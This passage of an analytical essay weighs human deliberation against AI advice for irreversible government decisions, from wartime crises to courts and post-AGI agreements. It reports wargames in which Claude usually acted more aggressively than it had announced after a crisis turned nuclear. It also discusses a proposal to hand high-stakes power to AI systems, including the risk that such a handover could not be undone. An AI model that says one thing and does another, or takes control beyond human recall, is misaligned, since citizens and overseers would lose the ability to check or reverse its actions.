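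In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public in 9.0 percent. These trials include many in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

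The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but they were also better at recognising the aircraft before they got any advice, and the researchers surveyed them three years later than the public. The adjusted figures account for the practice scores but not for the three-year gap.

Both groups failed to follow correct advice much more often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These rates probably overstate their distrust. Five easy rounds per cadet, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would give about 524 trials in all, close to the 516 the researchers counted. The count may therefore include trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues caution that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the result.

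The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* raises the possibility, based on its own experiments, that AI aids have little effect on soldiers' ethical choices, for better or worse, because soldiers may not pay them much attention.

These experiments show how individuals check a recommendation, often in seconds. A cabinet that argues for two weeks, advised by lawyers and intelligence chiefs and scrutinised by a hostile press, might catch far more errors than a cadet, but its members might also persuade one another to make a mistake.

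### Errors of slow deliberation

Governments have made some terrible decisions slowly. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961. President Kennedy and his advisers had time to think, but they asked few questions about the risks, heard few opposing views, and were reluctant to abandon a plan that had already taken so much work. More than a hundred people died. In 1986, tired managers under pressure from each other approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, and it broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

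Coglianese and Lai argue that an AI system should be compared with the people who now do the job, not with a perfect decision-maker. They don't claim that AI would have prevented either disaster. They cite research finding that when individuals share a bias, a group usually exaggerates it. More time to deliberate therefore won't help much if everyone in the group makes the same mistake.

Experts also forecast political events rather badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and found that they often did worse than simple statistical rules. He later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better, but governments don't usually choose ministers for their forecasting skill.

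AI has done well at some kinds of forecasting. Coglianese and Lai describe a study of American bail decisions, in which judges predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear if released. The researchers estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. In 2023, Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested. AI has had more difficulty forecasting politics. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions, although its organisers projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

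Coglianese and Lai think an agency should consider automation only if it has the money and staff, a precisely defined goal, data on many similar cases, and reason to believe new cases will resemble old ones. Decisions about war usually fail the last three conditions, while decisions about weather and bail can meet them. Modern language models can give advice on a new kind of case without a special dataset, so the data condition matters somewhat less, but officials still need many similar cases to find out how good the advice is.

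Some irreversible decisions are common, though. Child-protection workers decide every day whether to take a child from a family, and a wrong decision either way can do permanent damage. A government could test whether people alone, AI alone or people with AI advice make the fewest grave mistakes. People alone might make more than the others, and the high stakes are no reason to assume otherwise.

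### The case for following a better judge

Suppose that, out of 100 irreversible government decisions, people deliberating with AI advice would get seven wrong and the AI system alone would get four wrong. If delay does no harm and the errors are equally bad, leaving the decisions to people causes three extra permanent mistakes. The people harmed by those mistakes could reasonably ask why the government chose the worse method for the decisions that mattered most. On this view, irreversibility is a reason to use the most accurate method, as the earlier rule for comparing fast adoption with deliberation implied.

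Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous writer, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. The reasons given are that developers could make these systems more virtuous than people, that the systems could become much more intelligent, and that they could decide fast enough to cope with very rapid change. The essay is a personal guest post on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and is not Forethought's position.

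The proposal doesn't apply to today's models. Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the systems aren't secretly pursuing other aims. They should also have stable preferences, be very good at moral philosophy, and be willing to keep revising their values. And they should have succeeded at less important work, such as running a company, and advised people on high-stakes decisions for a while before making them alone.

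The argument about virtue has the weakest support. Bentham's Bulldog writes that AI systems are already nicer and friendlier than people, but politeness in conversation is poor evidence of how a system would behave if it controlled an army. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but usually did something more aggressive than it had announced after the crisis turned nuclear. Payne had asked it to play a leader in a game that allowed bluffing, so this doesn't prove that it would deceive a real government, but it suggests that low-stakes tests may not predict high-stakes behaviour.

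The argument about competence depends on whether anyone can measure how competent an AI system is. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a disastrous error in fewer than one case per thousand, an agency needs about 3,000 cases without one. Some irreversible decisions are too rare to provide that many cases, such as declarations of war, which the US Congress has made 11 times. Simulations can provide more, but they help only if the system behaves the same in them as it does in reality.

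Human leaders haven't been tested on 3,000 wars either, but they are familiar, and leaders of different countries tend to fail in different ways, whereas many governments might rely on copies of one model. People also understand roughly why other people make mistakes. By contrast, an article in War on the Rocks describes a situation in which commanders carry out an AI system's strategy that may be brilliant but that they can't understand. They couldn't tell whether the plan was brilliant or disastrous until they had tried it.

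Handing over power to AI might itself be irreversible. If AI systems controlled the courts and the army, people who regretted the decision might have no way to take it back. A government can't justify the handover by citing AI's superior judgment until it has established that superiority, and people have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. This decision, at least, therefore seems to need slow human deliberation, even if AI should make all the decisions that follow.

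### Irreversible decisions in quick succession

People may not have time to deliberate slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. If AI research effort matches that of all human scientists and keeps growing at anything like that rate, progress would speed up enormously.

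MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, with people thinking no faster than they did. They compare this to living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

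In such a period, governments would face several hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They might have to decide who may claim resources in space, whether some AI systems deserve legal rights, and how to control new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that by default governments would have no time for long deliberation or for learning by trial and error.

Their forecast could easily be wrong. They accept that slow or expensive experiments would hold back some fields, and the growth in computing that drives the estimate may not last. But even if only a few decisions arrive too fast, the third premise fails in those cases.

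Preparation can make the premise partly true. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to start on the institutions and laws now rather than leave everything to future AI systems, because some decisions will come before those systems are good enough to help. Governments can also agree in advance on rules that take effect only under stated conditions, as with the flood payments on the Benue. *How to make the future better* suggests a limit on claims to resources in space that would begin only once an intelligence explosion was under way, or once the space economy had reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

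Rules written in advance help only with foreseen decisions, and the early nuclear instructions show the risk of never revising them. When a decision is unforeseen, a government's best option may be a ban that expires after, say, six months, provided the ban itself does no permanent harm.

Governments also create some of the pressure to decide quickly themselves, since an army that says it has too many strikes to deliberate over could carry out fewer. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. If an AI system finds targets far faster than people can, that practical limit disappears, and an army could do far more damage without breaking any law. This argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says,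 but it gives a reason to go slowly even if the AI makes no mistakes.

### Agreements that have to come early

Waiting can eliminate a good option even when there is plenty of time to think. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Insurance works this way, since a homeowner can't insure a house that has already burned down.

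Moorhouse's main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. In it, each country starts with 10 units. Without a deal, each has an even chance of winning a race for advanced AI and controlling 10,000 units, or losing and keeping 1. Moorhouse assumes that each tenfold increase is worth the same to a country, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000, so both should strongly prefer it.

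Moorhouse calculates that both countries would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning, so a country that later becomes 95 percent sure of winning will refuse one. Waiting for information could help the government in the forest example make a better choice, but in this case the information removes one side's reason to agree.

Deals between countries would be hard to enforce, because a country that had pulled far ahead could break its promise and no court could stop it. Moorhouse suggests that the two countries could grow in step and watch each other, so that neither gets far enough ahead to cheat safely, or could begin with modest deals that expire. He also worries that people will make enormous commitments before they are wise enough. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes capping the share of future resources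 that anyone can commit, requiring people to show that they understand the terms, and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. The last safeguard is hard to design, because an agreement would protect nobody if the winner could easily cancel it.

Governments can reach an agreement early without rushing it. If the race is still years from its end, diplomats could spend two of those years negotiating the terms. Moorhouse gives governments a reason to start deliberating soon, but not to adopt an AI system's proposal immediately.

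### Who has the right to decide

Many people would object to letting an AI system make decisions about war even if tests somehow established that it made them better than any cabinet, because being right about a decision doesn't give anyone the authority to make it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines the reply to an expert who claims the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

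Leaders who start a war order some people to kill and others to risk death. Citizens can demand reasons from those leaders, vote them out and sometimes put them on trial. An AI system can give reasons, but it has no office to lose, and switching it off is not a punishment in any ordinary sense.

A president who takes an AI system's advice is as accountable as one who takes a general's, provided the president understood the advice well enough to defend it and was genuinely free to refuse it. The comparison is less convincing if the advice arrives every few minutes. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that when people struggle to question recommendations as fast as they arrive, human judgment risks becoming a matter of procedure. The president's signature would then show whom to blame, even though the president had not really made the decision.

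The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks punishment should communicate a community's condemnation to the offender and invite remorse. If he is right, a sentence must come from someone who can condemn on the community's behalf, and perhaps a machine can't do that, however consistent its sentences are.

But an innocent defendant has a much stronger interest in an accurate verdict than in a human one. If an AI system would convict half as many innocent people, those who insist on a human court are asking the innocent people whom the system would have acquitted to go to prison for a principle. I think this is the hardest objection for defenders of human authorship to answer.

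A partial answer is to let AI prevent punishment but never impose it. Suppose human courts convict 1,000 people, 20 of them innocent. An AI system flags 65 of the convictions as doubtful, including those of 15 innocent people, and other judges re-examine all 65. If they free the 15, only five innocent people remain in prison, and humans still decide every punishment. The other 50 reviews are unnecessary. This approach works because delaying a punishment usually does little harm, but it would not work for the dam, where preventing action could flood a city.

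Coglianese and Lai don't think American law requires a human decision-maker in every case. When courts ask whether a procedure is fair, they weigh the interests of the person affected, the risk of error and the burden on the government. An AI system that made fewer errors at lower cost would do well on that test, and Coglianese and Lai think courts might eventually require agencies to use one. They add that human officials can't fully explain their own thinking either. But they write mainly about administrative decisions such as benefits and licences, and a ruling that let an agency automate licensing wouldn't establish that an AI system may decide to go to war.

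The case for human authors may be strongest for constitutional change, since a people that governs itself has to make its own basic rules. Even so, people can come to accept a constitution that outsiders wrote. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946. Japan's parliament debated, amended and passed it, and it has since gone more than 75 years without an amendment, although some Japanese politicians still call it imposed. An AI system could similarly draft a constitution for citizens to debate for two years and then vote on, as long as they were free to reject it.

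Bentham's Bulldog replies more boldly that representative democracy is already a kind of handover, because voters let politicians decide for them. He adds that, on some theories, good decisions matter more than who makes them, and that AI systems might themselves deserve political rights. The comparison with politicians holds only to the extent that voters can remove the AI systems. Without that power, the arrangement would be closer to electing a government for life, but it would look fairly democratic if voters could remove the systems at the next election.

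Reversibility is a poor guide to which decisions need democratic approval to be legitimate. Destroying a herd of infected cattle is irreversible, but hardly anyone thinks it needs a vote in parliament. Most democracies require elected representatives to approve a one-year tax rise, even though it is easy to reverse. Anyone who reserves decisions for people on grounds of legitimacy should therefore choose them by asking who would have to answer for each one and to whom.

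### Evidence that would change minds

Defenders of slow human deliberation should stop claiming it is more accurate if AI systems repeatedly make fewer grave errors than well-run groups of people who have the same information and can consult the same systems. Tests of this would have to include deadlines, false information planted by adversaries, and problems unlike those the models were trained on. Researchers should record every prediction before anyone knows the outcome, so that neither side can explain away its failures.

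People who favour following AI should become more cautious if models keep changing their advice under deadlines when everything else stays the same. League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have set goals and whether they choose from a list. Adding a deadline to half of those games would also help settle the question Payne's design left open. People who favour following AI should also be more cautious if groups of people with AI advice consistently did better than the AI system alone, since the people would then be contributing something.

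Evidence about accuracy won't settle the disagreement over legitimacy, because someone who believes that a people must choose its own wars would object even to an AI system that never made a mistake, while someone who cares only about how many people die would not. Evidence about how officials use the system's advice is still relevant, because it can show whether they are really making the decisions. If they accept the advice in 999 of 1,000 cases, and also accept nearly all the errors that testers deliberately insert, they are deciding mostly in name only. Their role is real if they catch most of those errors and can explain in public why they followed the rest of the advice.
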